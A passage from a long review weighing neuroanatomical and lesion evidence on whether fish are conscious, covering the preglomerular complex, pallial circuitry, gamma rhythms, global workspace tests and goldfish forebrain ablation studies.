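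The fish route seems to mature late. In the green-labelled zebrafish, Bloch and colleagues saw no fibres in Dl at four weeks. A few green cells appeared in the complex at about six weeks and formed a prominent cluster by eight. Because larvae hunt and escape from predators long before this, the team suggests that larvae rely mainly on the tectum and that the pallium becomes more important for vision later. Yet in fish less than three weeks old, Trinh and colleagues recorded responses to light in the pallium and in the fibres that reach it from the complex. Both results could be right if the green label marks only some of the neurons, or appears only after they have made their connections.

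### How separate do the senses stay?

The complex contains several nuclei, or clusters of neurons. In goldfish, the anterior nucleus mainly relays sound to Dm, while a nucleus towards the back receives mostly taste signals. Different parts of the lateral nucleus handle vision, sound and the lateral line.

Woodruff quotes Ito and Yamamoto's (2009) conclusion that these pathways show "a considerable degree of modality-specific organization", much like those from the mammalian thalamus to the cortex. But Mueller, citing later tracing studies in goldfish, reports that most of the nuclei process input from two or more senses, and considers this a clear difference from the mammalian thalamus.

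Part of this disagreement is about scale, because the lateral nucleus as a whole serves several senses but could still keep them apart if each part handles only one. The goldfish imaging also showed that the signals end up in largely separate areas of the pallium, so any mixing in the complex does not erase the distinction between senses. This separation matters more for Key's argument than whether each sense has its own nucleus.

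The complex also varies between species according to the senses they rely on most. Wullimann's *Neural origins of basal diencephalon in teleost fishes* (2020) compares a mainly visual cichlid with the zebrafish, which has elaborate pathways for hearing and taste, and the elephantnose fish, which senses electric fields. The number and size of the nuclei differ greatly among the three. In the elephantnose fish, some nuclei send fibres to the cerebellum, a connection that few other teleosts have.

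The basic route to the pallium appears more constant. Estienne, Simion and colleagues (2024), in *Different ways of evolving tool-using brains in teleosts and amniotes*, made the brains of five species transparent and stained their fibres. They found a tract from the complex to the pallium in all five: a wrasse, a cichlid, a trout, a zebrafish and the Mexican tetra. This is a small sample, but the species come from several distant branches of the teleost family tree.

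Hearing also has a route through the thalamus itself. A nucleus in the teleost thalamus receives sound signals from the midbrain and has two-way connections with Dm. Anatomists have found these connections in goldfish and in two toadfish species that communicate by sound. But Mueller regards Dm as an amygdala, not a counterpart of the cortex, and so writes that fish have no thalamocortical connections. The claim that fish lack such connections therefore depends partly on how anatomists classify Dm.

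### Is the complex a kind of thalamus?

Anatomists have proposed three sources for the cells of the preglomerular complex. The traditional view is that the cells form in the posterior tuberculum, a part of the forebrain next to the thalamus, and move outwards to the side of the brain. The posterior tuberculum is large in fish and amphibians but has only a small counterpart in mammals. Others have argued that some or all of the cells come from the thalamus or the neighbouring prethalamus, because the gene *Pax6* is active in those regions and in cells that seem to be migrating towards the complex in young zebrafish and medaka. The most recent proposal is that most of the cells come from the midbrain.

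Woodruff notes that Mueller makes the preglomerular complex a main component of a "wider thalamus". Mueller uses this term for a broad region of the brain, including the posterior tuberculum, so that its parts can be compared with the mammalian thalamus. Sharks, lampreys and bichirs (an early branch of the ray-finned fish) all have a posterior tuberculum but no preglomerular complex. Mueller concludes that the complex evolved within the ray-finned lineage, in a common ancestor of sturgeons and teleosts, and came to resemble the thalamus independently.

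When Mueller wrote this, nobody had followed cells from their place of birth into the adult complex. Bloch and colleagues did so with a genetic switch. Their zebrafish carried a gene for a red fluorescent protein, kept off by a block. Only cells in a chosen part of the midbrain made an enzyme that could remove the block, and the enzyme worked only in the presence of the drug tamoxifen. A short dose of the drug therefore turned some midbrain cells red, and all their descendants stayed red wherever they went.

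The team gave the drug at various ages, from 24 hours to eight weeks after fertilisation, and examined the fish as adults. They found red cells throughout the preglomerular complex. From the number of these cells, Bloch and colleagues estimate that at least 60% of the complex comes from the midbrain. In fish that also had the green label for neurons projecting to Dl, some cells were both red and green, so at least some of the neurons that send visual signals to the pallium came from the midbrain. The team found such cells in fish treated at every age up to six weeks, though only one in those treated at six weeks, and none in those treated at eight weeks.

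The evidence for a midbrain origin is stronger for the complex as a whole than for its visual neurons. Each treatment produced only a few cells with both colours, sometimes one or two out of about 200 green ones. Bloch and colleagues still infer that most of the visual neurons come from the midbrain, because each dose was brief and could mark only a fraction of the cells passing through. This is reasonable, but it is an extrapolation. In one of the two lines, the enzyme was also weakly active further forward in the brain at 24 hours. That cannot explain the overall result, because by 48 hours the enzyme was limited to the tectal area, and later treatments still produced red cells in the complex. The team does not rule out a smaller contribution from the forebrain.

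### The reply from forebrain anatomy

Wullimann accepts that many cells in the preglomerular complex come from the midbrain but denies that this makes the complex part of the midbrain. New neurons form along the ventricles, and many move straight outwards along supporting fibres, while others travel sideways from different regions. Wullimann argues that only the outward movement determines which part of the brain a structure belongs to. For example, many inhibitory neurons in the mammalian cortex come from the subpallium, and the lateral geniculate nucleus of the thalamus receives inhibitory neurons from the midbrain, but neither structure is classified by the origin of those neurons. In zebrafish, supporting fibres run from the posterior tuberculum out to the preglomerular complex, so Wullimann assigns the complex to the forebrain.

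The geniculate nucleus is a good comparison, but the cells it receives from the midbrain are local inhibitory neurons, which adjust the signals passing through. In zebrafish, at least some of the cells from the midbrain carry signals on to the pallium. In a 2020 review responding to an earlier study by Bloch and colleagues, Wullimann wrote that the type of the midbrain cells was still unknown. Bloch and colleagues published their evidence about the visual neurons a few weeks later.

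Wullimann, Mueller, and Bloch and colleagues disagree about where the complex belongs, but they all reject a simple match between it and the mammalian thalamus. Wullimann (2022), in *The Neuromeric/Prosomeric Model in Teleost Fish Neurobiology*, still places the complex in the posterior tuberculum, but also says that it clearly does not come from the zone that produces the thalamus. Ocaña and colleagues still described the relationship between the two structures as unresolved in 2026.

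Bloch and colleagues also argue from the vertebrate family tree that strong visual pathways from the tectum to the pallium evolved separately in teleosts and in the group that includes mammals and birds. The lineages between them lack such a pathway. In amphibians, the thalamus sends most of its fibres to the subpallium. Bichirs have few sensory connections to the pallium, and their visual signals get there through a different nucleus. If the common ancestor of all these animals had a strong pathway to the pallium, several lineages must have reduced or lost it, so two separate origins are the simpler explanation.

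The family tree alone would not be enough to show that the routes evolved separately, because lineages can lose traits and anatomists have studied few species from the lineages in between. But it is consistent with the evidence from cell origins, and together they make separate evolution the better explanation. Hearing may be an exception, since Mueller thinks that teleosts and mammals share most of the pathway that carries sound to the thalamus, including its relay in the midbrain.

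### The return path

Rose's argument requires the pallium to send signals back to the source of its sensory input. In teleosts, these signals travel mainly through Dc, which sends excitatory fibres to the preglomerular complex, the tectum and many other sensory and motor structures. According to Woodruff, all of these send excitatory signals back to the pallium. Wullimann describes the connections between the preglomerular complex and the pallium as "massive" and reciprocal. *The Mormyrid Optic Tectum Is a Topographic Interface for Active Electrolocation* also reports two-way connections between Dc and at least one preglomerular nucleus in knifefish.

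The claim that the fish pallium lacks two-way links with its main sensory relay is therefore wrong. It is more accurate if limited to the thalamus proper, though even then the hearing pathway is an exception.

The loop may still differ from the mammalian one. Most areas of the mammalian cortex send fibres directly back to the part of the thalamus that supplies them. In a teleost, a visual signal that reaches Dl can return to the complex through Dc, where it may mix with signals from other divisions. This difference could matter if consciousness depends on exchanges between matching parts of the thalamus and cortex, as some theories based on mammals propose. The tracing studies show where the fibres run, but they don't establish what the feedback from Dc does. It could sharpen a particular sensory signal or change the activity of the whole complex, for instance when the fish becomes more alert.

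The pallium sends output to the inferior lobe as well as to the complex. This lobe is a structure on the underside of the brain that land vertebrates lack. Estienne and colleagues traced large bundles of fibres between the two, with most of the fibres seeming to run towards the lobe. The bundles are huge in wrasses and smaller in cichlids. The staining did not reveal them in trout or zebrafish, although a more sensitive tracer found some connections in zebrafish. The lobe also receives visual and taste signals by other routes, so in some teleosts much sensory processing may take place in a loop that has no obvious equivalent in mammals.

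### What the complex does with a signal

Two structures with similar connections can still process signals differently. In 2018, Avner Wallach and colleagues examined how preglomerular neurons process signals by recording from them in the brown ghost knifefish. This fish produces a weak electric field and detects nearby objects by how they distort it. According to Woodruff, the researchers held the fish still and moved objects near its body.

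Most of the electrosensory neurons responded when an object started or stopped moving, or when the researchers introduced or removed one. Their activity soon died down if the object stayed still or kept moving. The few visual neurons in the sample behaved similarly. The tectum's maps, by contrast, represent position.

As a knifefish swims past stationary objects, the neurons would therefore respond briefly at each new encounter, and the interval between two responses would correspond to the time between two objects. If the brain also has information about the fish's speed, it can work out roughly how far apart the objects are. With the direction of travel as well, it could build a map of the objects' positions relative to each other, which would remain useful wherever the fish went. The lateral line provides information about speed and the balance organs about direction, and according to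 Woodruff both kinds of signal reach the complex. Wallach and colleagues suggest that Dl assembles the map.

The recordings show that the neurons respond to encounters, but the fish could not move and so was not navigating. The experiment therefore could not show that the brain uses the intervals to measure distance. It is also uncertain where the signals come from. Woodruff says the complex receives the tectum's map and turns it into information about time. However, according to the paper on the elephantnose fish's tectum, one tracing study did not find evidence of tectal input to both of the knifefish nuclei concerned. Some of the signals may instead come straight from another part of the midbrain that processes the electric sense, in which case the complex would not be converting a tectal map.

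If Wallach and colleagues are right, the complex filters and modifies the signals it passes on, as the mammalian thalamus does. But if information about an object's position is largely lost in the complex, Dl may not receive an orderly picture of the scene, and Key's maps may be missing from that part of the fish pallium. The goldfish maps of touch and pitch show that this loss cannot affect every sense in every species, but it is still unknown whether information about visual position reaches Dl in goldfish.

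### What follows from separate evolution

If teleosts and mammals evolved their main pathways to the pallium separately, the argument that fish have experiences because they inherited the same circuit between thalamus and cortex that supports experience in humans would fail. Merker's theory would not be affected, because it relies on the midbrain, and fish and mammals inherited the tectum from a common ancestor.

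It would also leave open an argument from shared function. Key accepts structures that perform the same functions as a mammal's, so the origin of the preglomerular complex gives Key no reason to dismiss it. Key would have to identify something the complex fails to do, such as preserving visual position or returning signals to the right place. Recordings could test whether it does these things.

Rose expected that any separate basis for consciousness in fish would be a conspicuous new structure. The preglomerular complex is large and evolved within the ray-finned lineage. This does not make it a basis for consciousness, but it shows that vertebrates can evolve a new way of carrying sensory information to the pallium, which weakens Rose's assumption that vertebrates solve shared problems with shared structures.

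Separate evolution of the same arrangement may not be evidence that fish are conscious. Two lineages are more likely to arrive at the same arrangement if it solves a problem they share, but that problem may simply be how to sort signals from different senses and combine them to guide behaviour. Doing so could benefit an animal whether or not it felt anything.

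## Does the pallium have the circuits and activity linked to consciousness in mammals?

The goldfish maps are relevant to two of Key's five requirements. The other three are that the pallium has layers, columns, and strong connections between neighbouring columns and distant regions. Woodruff argues that some electrical activity in the fish pallium resembles activity that researchers associate with consciousness in people.

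### Hidden layers and columns in a knifefish

*Comparative anatomical and biophysical characterization of a hippocampal-like network* (Trinh, 2021) describes a search for orderly connections between neurons in Dl of the brown ghost knifefish. Under an ordinary stain, Dl looks much the same throughout, and its neurons have similar shapes and seem to be randomly placed. Neurons scattered this way can still have orderly connections. The results first appeared online in August 2015, between Key's two articles.

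Trinh and colleagues injected tiny spots of tracer into slices of living Dl. The tracer spread both ways along nerve fibres, so it marked the neurons that send fibres to the spot as well as the fibres that leave it. Some of the marked cells formed a band about 60 micrometres thick, parallel to the brain's surface. Others formed a column about 100 micrometres wide that ran inwards from the surface. The researchers call these layers and columns "cryptic" because they are visible only in the pattern of connections, not in the arrangement of the cells. The smallest injections were less than 30 micrometres across, so the width of the columns does not simply reflect the size of the tracer spot.

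Connections within a band are sparse. Two cells very close together have about a 6% chance of being connected, and at 110 micrometres apart, the chance is about a tenth of that. To test whether such sparse wiring could still link a whole group of cells, the team used the measured probabilities to generate 1,000 random networks of about 300 cells each. In about 930 of them, a signal starting in any cell could reach every other cell. Smaller groups were much less likely to be fully linked. A group of 300 cells occupies a patch about as wide as a column, which may mean that columns work as units, although Trinh allows that the match could be a coincidence. The calculation treats every connection as independent, whereas real neurons that share a partner may be more likely to connect with each other.

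Trinh suggests that a brief input could start activity that keeps circulating in such a network after the input ends, so that Dl could hold information for a short time. The tracing shows that the wiring would allow this, but not that it happens. *Cellular and Network Mechanisms May Generate Sparse Coding of Sequential Object Encounters*, a 2019 study of single Dl neurons in knifefish and goldfish, found that the cells do not fire easily and that each time one fires, its threshold for firing again rises. A few cells could not easily keep firing on their own, so any lasting activity would probably have to pass between many.

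### How they differ from the layers and columns of a cortex

The hidden structure of Dl only loosely resembles that of the mammalian cortex. The comparison below follows Trinh, except for the features of the cortex that Key describes.

| Feature | Knifefish Dl | Mammalian neocortex |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | Bands about 60 micrometres thick, visible only by tracing connections | Six layers, visible under an ordinary stain |
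| Cell types | Much the same at every depth | Different in each layer |
| Columns | About 100 micrometres wide and overlapping | Discrete in some areas, overlapping in others |
| Links within a column | Mostly from the surface inwards | In both directions between upper and lower layers |
| Inhibitory neurons | Fewer than 2% | About 10 to 20% |

Overlap also occurs in parts of the cortex, so it is not a serious difference. The direction of the connections matters more for Key's argument, because Key thinks two-way connections within a column amplify signals. In Dl, few connections within a column seem to run back towards the surface, so any amplification would have to come mainly from the connections within each band.

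Key also values layers because they keep different inputs apart. Nobody knows whether the layers in Dl do this, because the tracing did not show whether fibres from the preglomerular complex follow the bands, follow the columns or end at random. It is also unclear whether the bands and columns consist of different neurons. The team found no cell that belonged to both in 47 attempts, but the connections are so sparse that the team could have missed some.

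The tracing covers only one species. Visible layers seem to be unusual in teleosts, though the gobies that Gebhardt studied have them. *Immunohistochemical Profile of a Conspicuously Organized Structure in the Dorsal Forebrain* (2025) examines another exception, a small freshwater fish called the peacock gudgeon, but describes the typical teleost pallium as neurons loosely organised into regions. Demski and Beaver (2022), in *The Cytoarchitecture of the Tectal-Related Pallium of Squirrelfish, Holocentrus sp*, describe a coarser arrangement in a reef fish with very large eyes. A "cortex-like area" of small and medium-sized cells near the surface of its pallium sends fibres to larger cells in Dc below, which connect back to the tectum. This resembles the neocortex, where upper layers receive signals and deeper layers send them out, but in the squirrelfish the two levels are separate regions.

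These findings weaken Key's claim that the fish pallium has no layers and no repeated small circuits. They are much weaker evidence that fish are conscious, because layers and columns also occur in parts of the brain that few people associate with experience. Trinh lists the hindbrain lobes that process electric signals in knifefish and taste in goldfish, and a hindbrain nucleus that processes sound in mammals. Key can accept these examples because he regards layers and columns as necessary for experience but not sufficient.

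### Amplifying, sharpening and returning signals

Woodruff relies more on connections than on layers. The divisions of the pallium excite each other through two-way links, which can amplify a weak signal. A strongly active group of neurons can also excite inhibitory cells that quieten its less active neighbours, making the difference in activity larger. Woodruff reports that the pallium and the tectum both contain these two kinds of circuit.

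Much of the inhibition in Dl may come from outside it. Trinh estimates that fewer than 2% of Dl's neurons are inhibitory, based on anatomical work in *Organization of the gymnotiform fish pallium in relation to learning and memory* (Giassi, Harvey-Girard and colleagues, 2012). Yet Dl contains many inhibitory fibre endings, and Trinh thinks that many of them belong to neurons in the subpallium. Sharpening signals in Dl may therefore depend on a longer loop than in a mammal's cortex, which has plenty of inhibitory neurons of its own. Dl's overall plan may also be closer to that of the hippocampus, with which *Hippocampal-like circuitry in the pallium of an electric fish* (Elliott, Harvey-Girard and colleagues, 2017) compares it.

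Along the main route through the knifefish pallium, about 140,000 neurons in the preglomerular complex send signals to about a million in Dl, which send signals to only about 45,000 in Dc. Spreading signals over more cells can help a brain tell similar inputs apart. But Dc has only one neuron for every 22 in Dl, so the signals it returns to the tectum and preglomerular complex probably carry only a summary of the activity in Dl.

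A circuit is re-entrant if its regions keep exchanging signals, so that each alters the other's ongoing activity. This requires fibres that run in both directions, and signals that return soon enough, and to the right place, to affect processing that is still under way. Woodruff claims only that the pallium's connections "can serve as the basis for reentrant processing". To show that they do, researchers would have to block the returning signals and see whether the response changes, much as Key's magnetic pulse experiments did in people.

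Even working loops would not show that a fish is conscious. The spinal circuits for walking also contain loops, and they can work without the brain. The connections between a person's thalamus and cortex remain in place during dreamless sleep and general anaesthesia. Anatomy can show that a brain has the connections a theory requires, but not whether the animal is conscious at a given moment or at all.

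### Fast rhythms in the elephantnose fish

Recordings of neural activity could help fill this gap. Woodruff cites gamma rhythms, fast oscillations that some neuroscientists think bind the separate features of a scene. On this hypothesis, neurons that respond to an object's colour fire in step with neurons that respond to its shape, which marks the two features as belonging to the same object.

The main evidence comes from Prechtl, von der Emde and colleagues (1998), in *Sensory processing in the pallium of a mormyrid fish*. They studied 33 elephantnose fish. They anaesthetised each fish for surgery, paralysed its muscles and lowered fine electrodes into the pallium, mostly into Dm and the part of Dc beneath it. They then presented a tone, a flash of red light, a brief electric field or a small movement of the water, with more than seven seconds between stimuli. Most of the sites that responded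 did so to only one kind of stimulus, which agrees with later evidence for separate sensory areas in goldfish.

Sound, electric fields and moving water produced similar responses, with a sharp wave within about 50 milliseconds, followed by oscillations of 15 to 55 cycles per second and a slow wave that lasted 200 to 500 milliseconds. Responses to light were less consistent and came mostly from deeper sites. Prechtl and colleagues call the oscillations gamma activity, using a lower limit than is usual for mammals because fish are cold-blooded. The exact timing of the oscillations varied from trial to trial, so they were small or absent when the team averaged the trials.

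Prechtl and colleagues measured the coherence between neighbouring sites. Coherence is high when two sites keep a constant timing relative to each other at a given frequency. In six fish, coherence between sites about 200 micrometres apart fell after a sound, at about 35 to 55 cycles per second. If gamma rhythms bind features together, one might expect coherence to rise after a stimulus. It did rise after a flash of light in one fish, at slightly higher frequencies, but the team had too few suitable animals to say whether this was typical.

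They suggest that coherence might fall because a wave of activity travels across the tissue, as happens in turtle cortex. They take the changes as preliminary evidence that neighbouring groups of neurons cooperate. That interpretation is reasonable, but the changes aren't good evidence of binding, because the best-supported result was a loss of synchrony. The experiment also used separate, simple stimuli, so the fish had no object with several features to bind.

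Gamma rhythms are a poor sign of consciousness even in mammals. Some of the best-known experiments on gamma synchrony, in the late 1980s, recorded it in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats. Slices of rodent hippocampus kept in a dish can also produce them. Gamma rhythms may contribute to experience in an awake brain, but finding them in a fish doesn't show that the fish is conscious.

### Sustained responses and electroencephalograms

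Woodruff also cites responses that outlast the stimulus. In the elephantnose fish, a tone lasting a tenth of a second produced a response averaging more than half a second. In 2015 Elliott and Maler reported sustained responses, which they describe as "up states", in the dorsal pallium of another weakly electric fish. During an up state, a neuron's voltage stays closer to the level at which it fires. According to *Neural activity in a hippocampus-like region of the teleost pallium*, a 2019 study of navigation, the fish in these experiments could not move. Their neurons were silent until sensory input arrived, and then fired only a few times after a long delay.

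Sustained activity could keep information available for a decision. But during deep sleep and under anaesthesia, neurons in a mammal's cortex also alternate between periods of sustained activity, called up states, and periods of silence. An up state therefore shows that a network can stay active for a while, but not that the animal is conscious.

Researchers have recorded electroencephalograms, which measure the combined activity of many neurons, in Atlantic salmon, African catfish and turbot. Much of this work is done to make slaughter more humane by finding out when stunning takes effect. An electric stun can produce activity like that of an epileptic seizure, and the researchers infer that the fish is unconscious because a mammal with similar activity would be. This is a sensible precaution in case fish can suffer, and the recordings show when normal brain activity stops. But they can't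 show that the fish was conscious before the stun, because the researchers already assume this when they infer that the stun made it unconscious.

### The global workspace

Global workspace theory, which Maldarelli and Güntürkün apply to birds, gives a more specific sign to look for. In the version that the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, many specialised unconscious processes run at the same time and compete for a workspace that can hold very little at once. Only information that enters the workspace reaches the rest of the brain and becomes conscious. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues later developed a version based on neurons and their long-range connections. It predicts that a stimulus just too weak for a person to notice will cause activity in sensory areas that soon fades. If the stimulus is slightly stronger, activity should suddenly increase, spread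 to distant areas and last, which they call "ignition".

The best test, as with the crows, repeats a stimulus so faint that the subject notices it only on some trials. Because the stimulus is the same each time, it cannot explain any difference in brain activity between trials where the subject notices it and trials where it doesn't.

It is unclear which part of a fish's brain would serve as the workspace. Under the proposal by Zacks and colleagues, it would be the counterpart of the hippocampus, which most anatomists place in Dl. The hidden circuits of Dl might suit it to holding information, but a workspace must also connect with many other regions. The connections Trinh traced within Dl are very local, and Trinh contrasts them with the much more extensive connections within CA3, a part of the mammalian hippocampus. If Dl is part of a workspace, it probably has to reach other regions through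 its links with Dd and Dc.

### Has anyone seen ignition in a fish?

To find ignition, researchers would need a faint stimulus, a way for the animal to show whether it noticed the stimulus, and recordings from many parts of the brain. The crow experiments met the first two conditions but recorded from only one brain region. None of the fish recordings meets all three conditions.

The elephantnose fish come closest to meeting the second. They produce a continual series of electric pulses, and many speed up their pulses after a flash or a movement of the water. The paralysing drug weakened or blocked the pulses, but Prechtl and colleagues could still detect the commands for them with an electrode at the tail. These commands give a rough sign of when a stimulus affected the fish's behaviour. The responses in the pallium did not look noticeably different on trials when the commands sped up. If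 speeding up showed that the fish had noticed the stimulus, ignition should have made the responses on those trials different. But the stimuli were strong, so the fish may have noticed them every time and only sometimes reacted.

A different signal in these fish was more like an all-or-nothing event. In a few animals, a large, slow wave often appeared deep in the pallium after a stimulus, just before a burst of commands. On some trials the same stimulus produced no wave, and sometimes the wave appeared without a stimulus. Prechtl and colleagues suggest that it may accompany the start of orienting, when the fish begins to investigate something. A useful next step would be to look for the wave with faint stimuli. For now, it is weak evidence of ignition, because it occurred at only some sites and the fish could produce a burst without it.

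In the same study, each command to produce an electric pulse came with a wave at every site the team tested, from the hindbrain to the pallium. But much of this signal seems to have spread passively through the tissue from a strong source in the brainstem. Recording a signal across the whole brain is therefore not enough to show that distant regions are using the same information.

The 2026 zebrafish experiments are better for measuring activity in many places at once because they covered the whole forebrain, according to Norwegian SciTech News. Trinh and colleagues found neurons towards the front that responded strongly only when light and vibration came together, which shows that the pallium does more than pass signals on. However, the sudden increase in these neurons' activity depends on a combination of senses, while ignition depends on whether a stimulus reaches the workspace. The researchers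 did not vary the stimuli around the limit of detection or have the fish report them.

Young zebrafish would still be good subjects for a direct test, because they are nearly transparent. Researchers could train fish to respond to a faint flash and compare neural activity on the trials when they did and did not respond. However, the zebrafish in the 2026 study carried a protein that glows when calcium enters an active neuron, and the glow fades more slowly than the activity itself, so a brief neural response could look like a sustained one. A fish might also fail to respond because it lacks interest, so the researchers would need a task like the crows', with one response for "present" and another for "absent".

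Even a sudden, widespread and lasting response would not by itself show that a fish was conscious, because generalised epileptic seizures have all three features and people usually lose consciousness during them. Global workspace theory also requires the activity to carry specific information that other parts of the brain can use, so researchers would have to show that they could identify what the fish had detected from activity in distant regions.

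### Woodruff's concession

In a commentary on Woodruff's 2017 article, Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues asked whether fish have any mechanism for broadcasting information across the brain. Woodruff replied that the connections, gamma rhythms and sustained responses make this plausible, but called the conclusion "at best tentative". The experiments were designed to study sensory processing, learning and memory, not to separate the activity behind those functions from global broadcasting. Woodruff also accepts that the argument depends on the theory being right about humans.

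Woodruff adds that the workspace model need not apply to fish even if it applies to humans, because different brains might produce sentience in different ways. This means the case for fish consciousness doesn't depend on finding ignition, but also that finding it would support the case less, since Woodruff no longer treats the theory as a general account of what makes an animal conscious.

Evidence of a workspace would primarily be evidence of access consciousness. Whether it would also be evidence of experience depends on how closely access and experience go together. Block argues that people experience more than they can access, relying partly on a memory experiment that George Sperling published in 1960. Sperling briefly showed people three rows of four letters and numbers. They could recall only about four of the twelve characters, but said they had seen more. In another version, a tone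 just after the display disappeared indicated which row to report, and people could recall about three of the four characters in any row. Since they did not know in advance which row it would be, about nine of the twelve must still have been available when the tone sounded. Block concludes that they experienced more of the display than they could report.

Woodruff follows critics of Block who point out that people's claim to have seen more is itself a report. If people can report that they saw a full display, their experience of it must be accessible in some form, and attention then picks out the characters they name. On this view there is only one kind of consciousness, and its contents are available to guide thought and action. Evidence of access in fish would then be much more relevant to whether they have experiences. But the view also limits how far Woodruff can set the workspace question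 aside, because if conscious contents are always accessible, a sentient fish must somehow make what it experiences available to the rest of its brain, even if that doesn't look like ignition.

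## What do fish lose when parts of the pallium are removed?

Recordings can show that the pallium responds to a flash or a touch, but not which abilities depend on it. To find out, researchers remove or damage part of the brain and compare these fish with others that have had a sham operation.

### Fish without a telencephalon

Fish can survive the loss of the whole telencephalon. In *Telencephalon ablation impairs goldfish allocentric spatial learning in a "hole-board" task*, Durán, Ocaña and colleagues (2008) anaesthetised goldfish, lifted a piece of skull, sucked out both lobes through a fine glass tube and resealed the skull. The fish then had four days to recover. This operation removes the subpallium along with the pallium, so any ability the fish lose could depend on either.

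Fish without a telencephalon still swim well. Key cites experiments in which they fled from a small net as nimbly as intact fish, and others in which they escaped from an electric shock about as quickly. But Ribbink, in *The Behaviour and Brain Function of the Cichlid Fish Hemihaplochromis philander*, found that cichlids without a forebrain courted less, were less aggressive and did less of their own accord. They also took longer to respond to stimuli, and males could no longer tell males from females by sight. Key therefore goes too far in writing that fish without a telencephalon show "no clear evidence of deficits in normal behaviours".

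The best-studied loss is in learning to avoid a shock. In the usual test, a fish is in a tank with two compartments. A light comes on, and a shock follows unless the fish moves to the other side. The fish has avoided the shock if it leaves when it sees the light, and has escaped it if it leaves after the shock begins. Kaplan and Aronson trained tilapia to avoid shocks in *Function of forebrain and cerebellum in learning in the teleost Tilapia heudelotii* (1969). They removed only the olfactory bulbs from some of the comparison fish, which helps to separate the effects of losing the telencephalon from those of losing smell. Across many experiments of this kind, fish without a forebrain learned avoidance poorly, though many still learned it.

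These fish can still learn that a signal means danger. If a light regularly comes before a shock, a goldfish's heart begins to slow when the light appears. According to *Effects of local anesthesia of the cerebellum on classical fear conditioning*, this response survives removal of the entire telencephalon. It depends on the cerebellum, a part of the hindbrain that helps coordinate movement. Salas, Broglio and colleagues (2006) report in *Neuropsychology of Learning and Memory in Teleost Fish* that goldfish without a cerebellum never learn the response, although their hearts still react normally to the shock itself.

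*Non-mammalian models in behavioral neuroscience* describes a theory that divides avoidance learning into two stages. The animal first learns that a signal predicts something unpleasant, and then learns how to avoid it. A goldfish without a telencephalon seems to manage the first stage, judging by its heart rate, but has trouble with the second.

### Dm and learning to avoid a shock

Much of the work on smaller injuries comes from one laboratory at the University of Seville. Portavella García, Torres Ruiz and Salas García (2004), in *Avoidance Response in Goldfish*, taught goldfish to avoid a shock that came with a signal, damaged either Dm or Dl, and then tested whether the fish still avoided it. When the signal overlapped with the shock, damage to Dm disrupted avoidance but damage to Dl did not.

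According to Salas and colleagues, fish with damage to Dm got better at escaping the shock with further training, but not at avoiding it. Their loss was as severe as that of fish without a telencephalon. Fish with Dm damage also failed to avoid the shock when they had only one trial a day. The spacing matters because, when trials come close together, a fish still agitated from the last shock may dart away and seem to have avoided the next one.

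Experiments on zebrafish support a role for the telencephalon in learning to avoid a shock, and they don't require surgery. *Identification of a neuronal population in the telencephalon essential for fear conditioning* describes fish in which a toxin silenced one genetically marked group of neurons. The fish had five 20-trial sessions in one day. After the second session, normal fish avoided the shock on more than 60% of trials, and the altered fish did much worse. Both groups swam faster within a tenth of a second of the warning light coming on, so the altered fish could evidently see it.

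Woodruff thinks Dm may contribute to the unpleasantness of pain. If Dm makes a shock feel bad, a fish without it would have less reason to avoid the next one. In rats and monkeys, researchers use learned actions such as avoidance to distinguish felt pain from reflexes, because the animal has to do more than react.

But Dm might also connect a warning to an action without producing any feeling. Fish with damage to Dm still escape, which doesn't settle whether Dm produces feeling. Escape may not require an unpleasant feeling, as Key believes, or the feeling may depend on another part of the brain and survive the damage.

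### How to tell a map from a turn

A fish can find food in a familiar place by repeating a turn, by heading for an object near the food, or by remembering where the food is relative to several landmarks. Researchers call the last method allocentric, or map-like, because the fish represents places relative to one another rather than to itself.

In 1994, the Seville laboratory distinguished the first method from the last with a plus-shaped maze in a room full of visible objects. If the food is always at the end of the east arm, a fish that starts in the south arm has to turn right to reach it, and a fish that starts in the north arm has to turn left. So a fish that has learned only to turn right will fail from the north.

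*Spatial Cognition in Teleost Fish* (Rodríguez, Quintero and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which one group of goldfish learned to find food by making the same turn wherever they started, and another by going to the same part of the room. The researchers then tested the fish from new starting points. The first group kept making the turn they had learned, even when curtains hid the room. The second group went to the correct part of the room, whichever way they had to turn. They could still find the food when curtains hid some of the objects in the room, but got lost when curtains hid the whole room. A third group, trained so that either method worked, learned both and switched between them.

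In a later experiment, the laboratory trained goldfish to go to one place in the room and then damaged Dl, Dm or Dd. Only damage to Dl had an effect. It reduced the fish's success almost to chance, as much as removing the whole telencephalon did. The team also moved the maze so that a different arm ended where the food had been. Fish with a sham operation took the new route, while those with damage to Dl chose arms at random. These fish could still find food when a conspicuous object inside the maze marked it, so they could see, swim and look for food.

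### Twenty-five feeders

Fish that use different methods can do equally well in training, as Durán and colleagues showed with 16 goldfish, half of them without a telencephalon. They placed 25 identical feeders in a square grid on the floor of a round tank, 140 centimetres across, with five different objects around the grid. Only one feeder contained food, always in the same position relative to the objects. Grey curtains hid the room, and the researchers rotated the whole arrangement twice in each session and released the fish from four different points, so the fish could not rely on a fixed turn or a landmark outside the tank to find the food.

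Each feeder had a score from 1, for the correct one, to 0, for those furthest away, and a fish's score was the average for the feeders it tried. Fish without a telencephalon and intact fish both began at about 0.55 and reached the target, a score above 0.7 in two of three consecutive sessions, by session nine. The fish without a telencephalon made more errors in the first half of training but were more accurate than the intact fish by the end.

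The researchers then changed the objects and filled every feeder with fake food, so the fish could not see or smell real food.

| Change | Intact fish | Fish without a telencephalon |
|---|---|---|
| All five objects removed | Less accurate | Less accurate |
| All five objects rearranged | Less accurate | Less accurate |
| Yellow box near the food removed | No clear change | Less accurate |
| Any one of the other objects removed | No clear change | No clear change |

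The fish without a telencephalon had apparently learned to head for the yellow box. The intact fish could manage without any single object but needed the overall arrangement, and Durán and colleagues conclude that these fish used a map-like memory.

The key result, for the yellow box, is statistically modest. If the box made no difference, a drop that large would still occur about 4% of the time, and testing five objects made it more likely that at least one would show such a drop by chance. But the same laboratory found a similar pattern in a 2010 experiment after damage to Dl alone. According to Rodríguez and colleagues, fish with damage to Dl learned as well as the others but failed when the researchers removed the landmarks close to the food. Fish with damage to Dm performed like those with a sham operation.

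A fish could behave in a "map-like" way without consulting a map. An intact fish could have learned several landmarks separately and used some as backups. Rearranging the landmarks would confuse such a fish too, because they would then point in different directions. The new routes through the plus-shaped maze are better evidence of a map, although a fish might find some of them by swimming until its view matched one it remembered. Whether or not they have a map, intact goldfish use combinations of landmarks that fish without a telencephalon seem unable to use.

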